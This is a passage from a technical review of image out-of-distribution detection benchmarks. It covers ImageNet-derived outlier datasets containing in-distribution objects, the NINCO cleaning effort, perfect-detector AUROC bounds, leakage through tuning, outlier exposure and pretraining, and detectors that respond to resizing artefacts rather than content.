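| Places | 59.5 | 39.9 | 58.3 | 32.0 |
| Species | 66.2 | 40.7 | 49.5 | 16.3 |

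Both detectors scored much higher on the cleaned images than on Places, and Mahalanobis distance gained more. The two were only 1.2 points apart on Places, but Mahalanobis distance led by 7.9 points on the cleaned images. A researcher who saw only the original result could reasonably have concluded that the choice of detector hardly mattered. On Species, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector accepted, and that were counted as errors, contained an ID object.

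The cleaned samples are small, with only about 150 Places images left, so differences of a point or two between detectors mean little. The drops in the table are far too large for sampling noise to explain.

### How Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Of its 64 classes, 35 come from Species, seven from a dataset of food photographs, and three from Places. The rest come from other collections, including one of objects in nursing homes, and from new searches of iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites.

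Bitterwolf and colleagues first decided whether each candidate class was really outside ImageNet-1K, using WordNet's definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia. An ImageNet class can have several names, and they rejected a candidate if it fitted any of them. For example, one class is named both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", which is only the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan still fits the first name, so it can't be an outlier. The northern elephant seal passed, partly because it lacks the external ears of sea lions, which are an ImageNet class.

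They then looked at every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible or if they could not decide whether one was. They also removed images that did not show the outlier class, such as photographs of animal tracks, which are common on iNaturalist.

Nobody can easily keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the screen showed a vision transformer's five most likely classes beside each image. This sensible aid may have introduced a small bias. Inspectors are more likely to notice an ID object if its class is listed, so the ID objects they missed may be mostly ones that transformers also fail to recognize. A detector based on a transformer would tend to reject those images, and the rejections would be scored as correct.

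Clean labels make results for individual classes interpretable. With Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, the average FPR95 across the 64 classes was 27.5%. After the fur seals, cat-faced spiders and donuts described earlier, the hardest classes were glasses of milk and marbled newts (82% of each accepted as in-distribution), high heels (80%) and Lumholtz's tree-kangaroos (79%). The detector also accepted 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which the classifier often labeled as burritos, and 69% of the plates of spaghetti bolognese, which it labeled as carbonara. It accepted none of the California pitcher plants.

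The hard classes differ between detectors. On the same transformer, MSP accepted 97% of the Windsor chairs as in-distribution, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 15%. The energy score accepted 32% of the high heels, far fewer than Mahalanobis distance did. With a contaminated dataset, a researcher would have to check whether the accepted images were really outliers before counting them as errors.

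Bitterwolf and colleagues also cleaned eleven older datasets and released the 2,715 images that remained, so researchers can keep using those datasets without the mislabelled images.

### What would a perfect detector score?

The calculation here is original to this report. Suppose a share $p$ of the images labelled OOD are really ID. A perfect detector would score those images exactly like other ID images and give every genuine outlier a higher anomaly score than any ID image.

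In a random pair of one outlier and one ID image, the outlier is genuine with probability $1-p$ and then always ranks higher. With probability $p$ it is really an ID image, and ranks higher half the time. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}.$$

The FPR95 threshold accepts 95% of the mislabelled images, like any other ID images, and none of the genuine outliers, so

$$\text{FPR95} = 0.95\,p.$$

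For SSB-hard, where $p$ is about 0.416, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of 79% and an FPR95 of 40%. Both figures would look mediocre on a dataset with correct labels. Noda and colleagues pooled images from SSB-hard and NINCO. About 37% of that pool should contain ID objects, so a perfect detector would get an AUROC of about 81%. The best of their nine detectors reached 82.5%.

This also affects OpenOOD's near and far labels, since a detector could do badly on SSB-hard simply by recognising ID objects.

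If real detectors treated the mislabelled images like other ID images, no published AUROC could exceed $1-p/2$. Many do. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports the best result from a pool of 21 detectors on each of several datasets:

| Dataset | Perfect AUROC (%) | Best AUROC in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (%) | Lowest possible AUROC on images with ID objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 70.3 | 94.6 | 90.9 |
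| SSB-easy | 73.3 | 92.1 | 85.2 |
| SSB-hard | 79.2 | 92.7 | 82.5 |
| Textures | 87.2 | 94.1 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-O | 89.9 | 95.8 | 79.2 |

The last column follows from the other two. A detector's AUROC on a whole dataset, $A$, is a weighted average of its AUROC on the genuine outliers and its AUROC on the images with ID objects. Even if it ranked every genuine outlier correctly, its AUROC on the others would have to be at least

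$$\frac{A - (1-p)}{p}.$$

The best detector ranked a Places image with an ID object as more anomalous than an ordinary ImageNet photograph in 90.9% of pairs. A perfect detector would do so in half of them.

Results on Textures support the same conclusion. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) changed the features that a detector reads. Networks usually average each feature over the whole image. DAVIS either adds a measure of how much the feature varies or replaces the average with the peak value. On a ResNet-50, this gave an AUROC of up to 98.1% on Textures. That is higher than the perfect score, which is 87% for the full dataset and 90% for the version without the four overlapping classes. To reach 98.1% on either version, the detector must have ranked images with ID objects as more anomalous than ImageNet photographs in at least 90% of pairs.

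Bitterwolf and colleagues know which of their own test images contain ID objects, which allows a more direct check. ViM on a large ResNet with ImageNet-21K pretraining accepted 5.5% of their full Textures sample and 2.1% of the cleaned sample. A perfect detector would have accepted 24% of the full sample. ViM must therefore have accepted only about 15% of the images with ID objects, when it should have accepted 95%.

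Some detectors come closer to the assumption. The same arithmetic applied to the earlier cleaning results shows that MSP and Mahalanobis distance accepted between 73% and 85% of the Places and Species images with ID objects. The formula therefore roughly describes those two detectors, but it fits ViM on Textures poorly.

Real detectors can beat the "perfect" score, but only by flagging images with ID objects more readily than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Better detection of genuine outliers can't fully explain a rise in AUROC on Places from 70% to 95%. The detector must also have become better at telling Places photographs from ImageNet ones regardless of what they show, perhaps through differences in source or composition. A small or half-hidden object might also make the whole image look unusual, in which case flagging it may not be a mistake.

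### Does an ID object in the background make an image ID?

Bitterwolf and colleagues count any image with an ID object as ID, but one can reasonably object to this rule. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even though it may show several things, and an ImageNet classifier likewise gives one name per image. Most people who submitted the photograph of the flying fox would want to know what the animal was, so "orange" would be a poor answer and a detector that flagged the photograph would be useful. On this view, the transformer made a real error in accepting the flying fox, and the audit overstates the contamination.

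The objection is strongest for background objects and hardly applies to categorical contamination, since a hayfield image shows the in-distribution class "hay" and a rainbow lorikeet belongs to the class "lorikeet". It is also weak for the zebras, because a zebra is often the main subject of a "striped" image. Bitterwolf and colleagues report one share per dataset without separating main subjects from background objects, so their figures don't show how much of the 59.5% for Places would remain under the narrower definition, though the overlapping classes suggest that much of it would.

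They reply that existing benchmarks already assume that test outliers contain no ID objects, even in the background. They also argue that a test containing ID objects will become less reliable as classifiers improve. A future classifier may correctly identify a half-hidden object that today's classifiers miss, and the benchmark would count that improvement as a failure.

Their practical case seems stronger than their definition. Benchmark designers can leave out the flying fox photograph without settling whether it is OOD. NINCO's images are outliers under both definitions, which makes errors on them easier to interpret. However, researchers can't use NINCO to test how detectors handle a new object next to a familiar one. A deployed classifier will encounter many such scenes, and testing detectors on them properly would require labels that identify which object matters.

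### The same datasets after the audit

Three years after Bitterwolf and colleagues published their findings, researchers still use most of these datasets. Hassan and colleagues (January 2026) tested on Places, Textures, SSB-hard and ImageNet-O, alongside NINCO and three others. Their best AUROC on SSB-hard with a ResNet-50 was 77.4%, close to the 79% a perfect detector would get. But the FPR95 was 78%, about twice a perfect detector's 40%, so the detector was still accepting many genuine outliers as in-distribution. On a contaminated dataset, even an AUROC close to a perfect detector's is weak evidence of how good a detector is.

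Researchers who keep using the older datasets often know about NINCO, a cleaner one. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes NINCO as free of noise and contamination, and also tests on SSB-hard, which it describes as containing classes outside ImageNet-1K. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for machine learning with uncertainty estimates, explains that NINCO's makers wanted to fix known contamination in older test sets, and says that SSB-hard shares no classes with ImageNet-1K.

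Switching to a newer benchmark suite may not help either. After reporting the duplicate photograph, De la Jara and colleagues adopted OpenOOD v1.5, which they say avoids these known problems. Its ImageNet test leaves out Places and SUN but still includes Textures and SSB-hard, which both contain many ID objects.

Researchers probably keep using flawed datasets mainly because they need comparable results, and each paper that uses one gives the next a reason to use it too. Some researchers have found ways around this. *COSTARR* leaves datasets with more than 20% contamination out of its main results and reports them separately. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports results on the original datasets, on a pool of the cleaned samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues released, and on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, two datasets designed to avoid contamination.

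*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also describes the opposite problem of outliers among the ID images. Its benchmark consists of 655 outliers from the ImageNet-1K validation set, the usual source of ID test images. It was the hardest of the 14 datasets compared, and even the best detector accepted 65% of its images as ID. The 655 images are about 1.3% of the validation set, but FPR95 depends on the 5% of ID images that the detector scores as most anomalous. If a detector correctly flags some of these outliers, an ordinary benchmark counts them as wrongly rejected ID images.

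## What happens when a detector has already seen outliers like those in the test?

Even a dataset with no ID objects can give a misleading score if the detector's makers had access to it, or to a very similar one, while building the detector. Information about the outliers can reach the detector through its settings, extra training images, pretraining or a list of words.

### Settings tuned on the test outliers

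ODIN has two settings, the constant $T$ that divides the logits and the size $\varepsilon$ of the change it makes to each image. The original Mahalanobis detector also has an $\varepsilon$, plus a weight for each layer it combines. Zhang and colleagues list both detectors' original papers among those that used test data to choose such settings. They say that tuning on test outliers violates basic principles of machine learning and makes results look too good.

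Tajwar and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They ran both detectors on 16 ID-OOD pairs, first with fixed settings ($T = 1000$ for ODIN, $\varepsilon = 0$ for both) and then with whichever settings gave the best AUROC on each pair. ODIN had 44 combinations to choose from and Mahalanobis distance, which used only the penultimate layer, had 11. These are AUROC scores (%) for five of the pairs:

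| ID data | Outliers | MSP | ODIN, fixed | ODIN, tuned | Mahalanobis, fixed | Mahalanobis, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 96.2 | 88.1 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.2 | 83.1 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

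With CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN by 6.9 points on fixed settings but lost by 1.9 once both were tuned. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and the same outliers, ODIN led on fixed settings and Mahalanobis distance led after tuning. These reversals are not visible in the overall count, where ODIN beat Mahalanobis distance on four of the 16 dataset pairs before tuning and five after. Tuning made almost no difference when one CIFAR dataset served as outliers for the other.

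The effect can be much larger when training data are scarce. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 for training and house numbers as outliers, tuning raised ODIN's AUROC from 55.5% to 93.5%. MSP scored 60.5%.

Luck probably doesn't explain gains this large, since the test sets contain thousands of images and the search covered only 44 combinations. The tuned detector really is better at finding house numbers, but its settings don't carry over to other outliers. On CIFAR-100, the best $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 when the outliers were house numbers and zero when they were CIFAR-10 images. Even for the same pair of datasets, the value that worked best with all the training data did very badly with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues found no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ without outliers, and a poor choice can make ODIN worse than MSP.

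The same thing happens when researchers choose features instead of settings. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage. They found the main directions of variation in the combined features of ID images and test outliers, and kept the number of directions that gave the best AUROC. This improved the detector by more than ten points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But when they chose the directions using ImageNet-OOD, the detector got worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

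OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside separate validation outliers for tuning. For the CIFAR tests, these are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that the test set leaves out, and for ImageNet they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. This is a large improvement, but the separation is incomplete because Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O are also test datasets. A detector's settings could still be tuned to how their images look.

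### Training on extra outliers

Outlier exposure, a method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, trains the classifier itself on images labelled as outliers. With $K$ classes, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{extra}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on ID images, which falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. The second is smallest when the network assigns an extra image the same probability, $1/K$, for every class. With ten classes, its minimum is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A network that gives one class 91% and each of the others 1% has a loss of 4.15 on that image, so training pushes it towards being unsure about such images. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.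 After training, an ordinary score such as MSP should find outliers more easily, at least if they resemble the extra images.

A fair test therefore needs training outliers that differ from the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues admit that the training and test outliers in the first version of OpenOOD shared classes, which "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

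Version 1.5 has new sets of training outliers. The set for the CIFAR tests, TIN-597, contains the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, minus 203 that were removed using WordNet because they were related to CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers are the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes. Version 1.5 provides none for the full ImageNet-1K test, because its developers found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test outliers, and no method that trains on outliers had succeeded on that test.

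These are the AUROC results (%) in version 1.5, averaged over three training runs:

| ID data | Near, MSP | Near, outlier exposure | Far, MSP | Far, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure has by far the best near-OOD score in the comparison, but several detectors that use no extra data beat it on the far-OOD datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD datasets. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet have different classes, but both consist of ImageNet photographs.

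The averages are compatible with an extreme version of this explanation, in which the network learned to spot ImageNet photographs and nothing useful about the CIFAR-10 images. The near score is the mean of the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on Tiny ImageNet would also give 88.3%. An even gain on both datasets would give the same average.

The CIFAR-10 results don't fit so well. With the same extra images, AUROC rose by 5.3 points on the far group, nearly as much as on the near group (6.8 points). None of the far datasets comes from ImageNet, so a shared source can't fully explain that gain. Perhaps a network with only ten classes benefits more from training on images outside them, but these results don't test that.

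On ImageNet-200, the ID images and the training outliers come from the same collection, so the network can't tell them apart by source and has to learn something about their content. The gain on near outliers was only 1.5 points, and some of that may come from overlap between the training outliers and SSB-hard, one of the two near datasets. Many of the ImageNet-1K objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in SSB-hard probably belong to the 800 classes used as training outliers, so the network was trained to make low-confidence predictions on them, even though the class names differ. NINCO, the other near dataset, doesn't have this problem because it excludes all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.

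Training on extra outlier images does not by itself guarantee better detection. MCD, which trains several classification heads to make different predictions on these images, had a near-OOD AUROC of 77.1% on CIFAR-100, lower than that of MSP trained without outliers.

Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with TIN-597 and found better detection on most of the outlier datasets but not on MNIST, which looks very unlike the training outliers. They also found that outlier exposure reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of the ID classes with a changed source or appearance, such as blurred or noisy ones. The usual tests miss this drop. In OpenOOD's tests, accuracy on ordinary ID images fell by at most 0.6 points. Outlier exposure teaches the network to be unsure about unfamiliar images, which may include strange-looking photographs of familiar objects.

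Another option is to add a "something else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but didn't work well for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Pretraining on the outlier classes

Pretraining exposes many classifiers to a large share of the test outliers. Li and colleagues cite Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) among the studies showing that large-scale pretraining improves OOD benchmark results. A typical approach is to train a network on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tune it on ImageNet-1K. The final classifier can output only the 1,000 ID classes, but its features may still separate thousands of others.

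Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this kind of pretraining greatly improved detection on NINCO, especially for detectors that use features. Pretraining on more images was not enough by itself. Several networks pretrained in other ways, including on CLIP's image-text task, were among the most accurate classifiers in the comparison but were surprisingly poor at detection.

They also checked whether the benefit was limited to outlier classes the network had already seen. They split NINCO's classes into those that belong to an ImageNet-21K class and those that don't, which gave groups of 55 and nine. The 55 must be the overlapping classes, because otherwise the group averages would not match the overall average. Most of NINCO's classes are therefore new to a classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K but not to one pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

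Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference in how pretraining affected the two groups, and they advise caution because the groups differ in size and difficulty. Their figures do suggest a pattern, though, if one compares versions of the same architecture with and without pretraining. The table shows how many points pretraining took off the average FPR95, so a larger number means a greater benefit:

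| Network | MSP, overlap | MSP, no overlap | Mahalanobis, overlap | Mahalanobis, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 18.3 | 13.5 | 33.8 | 24.9 |
| Swin v2 | 20.9 | 6.1 | −1.8 | 18.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 18.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| DeiT3, 384 pixels | 6.8 | −2.5 | 9.1 | 16.3 |
| DeiT3, 224 pixels | 6.2 | 1.3 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| BiT | 12.1 | 4.5 | 32.1 | 42.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 14.6 | 14.1 | −1.1 | 3.5 |

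Pretraining helped MSP more on the overlapping classes with all seven networks, as one would expect if earlier exposure to the outliers helps. It helped Mahalanobis distance more on the other classes with six of the seven. One possible reason is that pretraining gives familiar outliers distinct features, which makes the classifier less confident about them without necessarily moving them far from the ID classes. One group has only nine classes, so the result could also depend on the particular classes in it. Either way, previous exposure doesn't explain the whole benefit of pretraining.

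Li and colleagues' comparison of 54 models gives stronger evidence that earlier exposure to the outliers helps MSP. With ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, AUROC generally rose with classification accuracy. Among the most accurate models, however, AUROC was much higher for vision transformers and ConvNeXts pretrained on ImageNet-21K than for other models with nearly the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of ImageNet-21K images, so the pretraining data had included the outliers. Results on SSB-hard may be inflated in the same way, because its images also come from ImageNet-21K.

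Benchmark rules are less strict about pretraining data than about outlier exposure. OpenOOD v1.5 requires extra training outliers to have different classes from the test outliers, but makes an exception for the pretraining of large models such as CLIP and DINOv2. These models can't be tested without some exception, because nobody can assemble a varied set of ordinary photographs and be confident that a model trained on web-scale data has never seen anything like them.

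For such a model, "unseen" usually means only that a class is missing from the list of ID names. An elephant seal can be an outlier in this sense even if the model was trained on thousands of images of them. This definition is reasonable for a deployer who wants to know whether an image belongs to one of the listed classes. But a good result then shows that the model can separate listed classes from unlisted ones that may have been in its training data, and gives little evidence about how it handles classes that were not.

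Web-scale pretraining hasn't solved the easier version of the problem either. With the largest DINOv2 model Li and colleagues tested, MSP still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution at the usual threshold, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. Even a linear classifier they trained on labelled examples to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution DINOv2 features had an AUROC below 95%.

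### Lists of words for things outside the task

A detector based on CLIP can get information about outliers from text. The basic version, MCM, compares an image with the names of the ID classes and applies a softmax to the similarities. NegLabel adds roughly 10,000 words from WordNet that are meant to describe things outside the ID classes. If a photograph of an elephant seal matches one of these words better than "sea lion", NegLabel can use that match, which MCM doesn't compute, to flag the photograph as an outlier.

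Some outlier datasets, such as SSB-hard, take their class names from WordNet too, so NegLabel's word list can contain many of those names, or names close to them, even if it was built without looking at the test outliers.

In an audit of detectors for vision-language models, De la Jara and colleagues compared NegLabel with MCM on different ID datasets. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points better than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST. Their main results table gives slightly different gaps. In the MNIST test, it shows that NegLabel accepted 69.0% of the outliers and MCM accepted 30.8%.

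De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversal to WordNet's coverage. NegLabel is meant to choose words that suit the ID classes, but it picked almost the same list for every ID dataset. Between 89.5% and 93.0% of the words for the other ID datasets were also on the list for ImageNet. The list worked well for telling ImageNet classes from other kinds of photograph, but badly for telling handwritten digits from outliers.

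A broad vocabulary is a legitimate resource that a deployer can also use, and De la Jara and colleagues don't accuse NegLabel of leaking the test answers. But the vocabulary makes NegLabel's 13-point advantage on ImageNet hard to interpret. The advantage could come from a generally better way of detecting outliers or from having suitable words for these particular ones, and the failures on CIFAR-100 and MNIST suggest that the words matter a lot. Researchers could test this more directly by removing the names of the test outliers and closely related terms from the vocabulary and measuring how much of the advantage remains.

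### What if the deployer knows the likely outliers?

People who deploy a detector often know some of the outliers it will receive. The operator of a factory camera can expect dark frames and a covered lens, and a hospital may know which other kinds of scan people upload by mistake. It would be strange to forbid them from using those examples just because outliers are supposed to be unknown in a benchmark.

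Tajwar and colleagues make a related argument that detecting any outlier is too broad a problem, and suggest narrower ones, including some where outliers are available for tuning. Their results give this some support. With a tenth of the training data, ODIN beat MSP on 13 of the 16 pairs with fixed settings and on all 16 with tuned ones. But tuning didn't produce a stable order between ODIN and Mahalanobis distance, since tuned ODIN won on five pairs with all the training data and on ten with a tenth of it.

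Li and colleagues are more doubtful about training on a "something else" class, because it works only if the class's examples represent the outliers that will arrive later. They consider this unrealistic in many applications. In autonomous driving, for instance, outliers will certainly occur, but they will be different each time.

Both positions seem right for the cases they address. If covered lenses are common, it makes sense to train on images of them, but that training gives no reason to expect the detector to notice an unfamiliar animal on the road. Overlap between training and test outliers is a fault only when researchers present the result as performance on unknown inputs. If the stated aim is to catch known types of outlier, the test should contain new images of those types, preferably from other cameras or sites. Tajwar and colleagues did not meet this standard in their tuned results,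 because they chose the settings on the same images they used for scoring.

Anyone deploying a detector who also cares about unexpected kinds of outlier needs a second score, measured on kinds not used for training or tuning. Li and colleagues' keyboard-and-porcupine network shows why the two scores should be reported separately. An average over all the remaining CIFAR-100 classes would combine its success on bottles with its failure on hamsters, and the result would depend mostly on how many classes of each sort the test included.

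## Do detectors respond to new content or to how the images were made?

A detector can score well on unseen outliers without responding to their content. Outliers from a different source usually differ from the ID images in sharpness, noise, framing or style, and any of these differences may be enough to separate them. The score is then weak evidence of how the detector would handle a new kind of object in an ordinary photograph.

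### Resized images with visible damage

The simplest example involves the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that were released with ODIN and became popular outliers for the CIFAR datasets. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) noted that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in these images.

To find out how much the noise gave away, they built a detector that needs no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values, a quantity called total variation:

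$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j \text{ neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

The anomaly score is the gap between an image's total variation and the average for the training images. The table shows its AUROC (%) with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, next to that of MSP on a trained classifier:

| Outliers | Pixel score | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, faulty resizing | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, faulty resizing | 90.5 | 88.3 |
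| LSUN, correct resizing | 44.1 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, correct resizing | 52.8 | 87.4 |
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 |

The pixel score beat the classifier on both damaged datasets. On the versions that Tack and colleagues resized correctly, the pixel score was near or below chance.

MSP lost only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet, so it had relied little on the noise. Detectors trained without class labels lost more. One trained to predict an image's rotation fell from 89.2% to 77.7% on LSUN, and CSI, the method Tack and colleagues proposed, fell from 97.5% to 90.3%. The corrected datasets also contain a different selection of images, so the noise may not explain all of each drop.

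OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out both damaged datasets because their artefacts make detection trivial. It keeps SVHN, a dataset of house-number images that has a milder version of the same problem. These images are undamaged, but the pixel score still reaches 85.9% on them, only 2.7 points below MSP. A good result on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a detector has recognised the digits as new. By contrast, the pixel score is near chance on CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source as CIFAR-10.

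### House numbers that seem more normal than the training data

An older approach to detection had a stranger form of this problem. A generative model learns a probability density $p(x)$ over images, so an obvious way to detect outliers is to flag any image with a low density. Researchers had proposed this by 1994, and many expected it to be safer than relying on a classifier's confidence.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that can compute the exact density of an image, on CIFAR-10. They measured bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.389. On average, the house numbers therefore had a higher density under the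 model than new images from the dataset it was trained on.

Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the whole image. A typical house-number image therefore gets a density roughly $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other kinds of generative model did the same. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than new pictures of clothing. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers (SVHN), it did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 detects SVHN much worse than guessing would, and Tack and colleagues list its AUROC as 8.3%.

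One explanation is that these models give simple images a high density regardless of what the images show. In support of this, adjusting Glow's score for image complexity raised its AUROC on SVHN to 95.0%. But on CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10, the adjustment raised AUROC only from 58.2% to 73.6%. With another model, PixelCNN++, it barely changed AUROC on CIFAR-100 (52.6% to 53.5%).

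Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, start from a second puzzle, that the models never generate the images to which they assign such high densities. They argue that a high density doesn't imply a high probability, because probability is density multiplied by volume. If the region of house-number images were 47% as wide as the region of CIFAR-10 images along each of the 3,072 dimensions, its smaller volume would cancel the whole $2^{3300}$ advantage in density. Their detector therefore combines the density with an estimate of the number of directions in which the data can vary around the image.

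*Resultant* (2024) reviews several such explanations and concludes that the fundamental reasons remain unresolved. It also points out that the complexity explanation doesn't help when the ID images and outliers are equally complex. OpenOOD leaves out generative detectors, partly because nobody has shown that they work at ImageNet scale.

### Building outliers from the same source

Testing whether a detector responds to content requires outliers that differ from the ID images in content but little else. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD for this purpose. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, because these were collected in the same way as the ImageNet-1K images, and then removed classes that could confuse the result.

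They first removed the 1,000 ID classes and all their broader and narrower terms in WordNet. This excluded "frozen dessert", which includes the ID class "ice cream". They also removed everything under "organism", where WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. For example, "herbivore" contains photographs of cattle, although WordNet does not connect it to the ID class "cattle".

Yang and colleagues next dealt with cases like the cat shown to a dog-and-vehicle classifier, which may have learned only to tell animals from vehicles. For each ID class, they looked for the most general category that still separated it from the other ID classes, and excluded everything in that category. If the only ID classes were dogs and vehicles, this rule would exclude all animals, including cats.

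Finally, they spent 20 hours looking at samples of 50 images from the remaining classes and kept 637 classes that people can tell apart from the ID classes. They dropped "aqualung", for instance, because nearly every photograph of one shows a scuba diver, which is an ID class. They then reviewed individual images for six hours and kept 31,807. That is only about a second per image, so some ID objects probably remain in the background, but the class selection should have removed most of the contamination that affects older datasets.

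This care also makes the test narrower. ImageNet-1K contains many animals, but ImageNet-OOD has no living things, so it can't test whether a detector would flag the elephant seal.

### Drawings, an ostrich and untrained networks

Yang and colleagues first compared ImageNet-OOD, which has unfamiliar content in a familiar style, with ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. They used a separate network, trained without labels on a different collection of photographs, to measure each image's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image. They then divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances and calculated an AUROC for each group with a ResNet-50.

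More distant images were easier to detect in both datasets. But at similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions better than they detected the new classes. For each of these three detectors, Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset's results, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two intercepts did not overlap.

An intercept is the predicted AUROC at a distance of zero, so this comparison is most convincing if the two lines have similar slopes. It also depends on how the separate network measures distance. If that network is largely insensitive to style, a drawing and a photograph at the same measured distance may not be equally unusual for the classifier. Long and colleagues found that covariate shift had a weak effect among ordinary photographs, but they also found that strong styles could make images easier to detect, so their findings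 are compatible with this result.

Detectors reacted differently when Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird in one photograph of an ostrich, which is an ID class. Before the zoom, MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked the photograph as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, the classifier still named the bird correctly with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked the photograph as more normal than 95.3% of the outliers. That figure fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct.

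The zoom must have lowered the overall level of the logits, which affects energy but not MSP. One image can't show how often this happens, but zooming is an ordinary camera adjustment.

The last check ran detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. Yang and colleagues argued that, because these networks had learned nothing, the detectors should separate ID images from outliers no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 50%. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was about 50%. But they flagged severely blurred ImageNet photographs as outliers, rated very noisy ones as more normal than the originals, and tended to accept the renditions in ImageNet-R as ID.

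The argument applies to detectors that use only the classifier's outputs. It applies less well to Mahalanobis distance or KNN, whose stored training features carry some information about the ID data even when the network is untrained. The test does show that blur and noise can affect the score without any learning, and that ImageNet-OOD has no equally obvious low-level difference from ImageNet-1K. It doesn't show that trained networks use pixel statistics in the same way. The renditions scored as normal with an untrained network but as anomalous with a trained one.

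### How much of the progress remains?

Yang and colleagues then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC (%) for detecting new classes. In the first two columns of results, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last two, they are renditions or sketches of ImageNet classes, which a detector of new classes should accept.

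| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | Renditions vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
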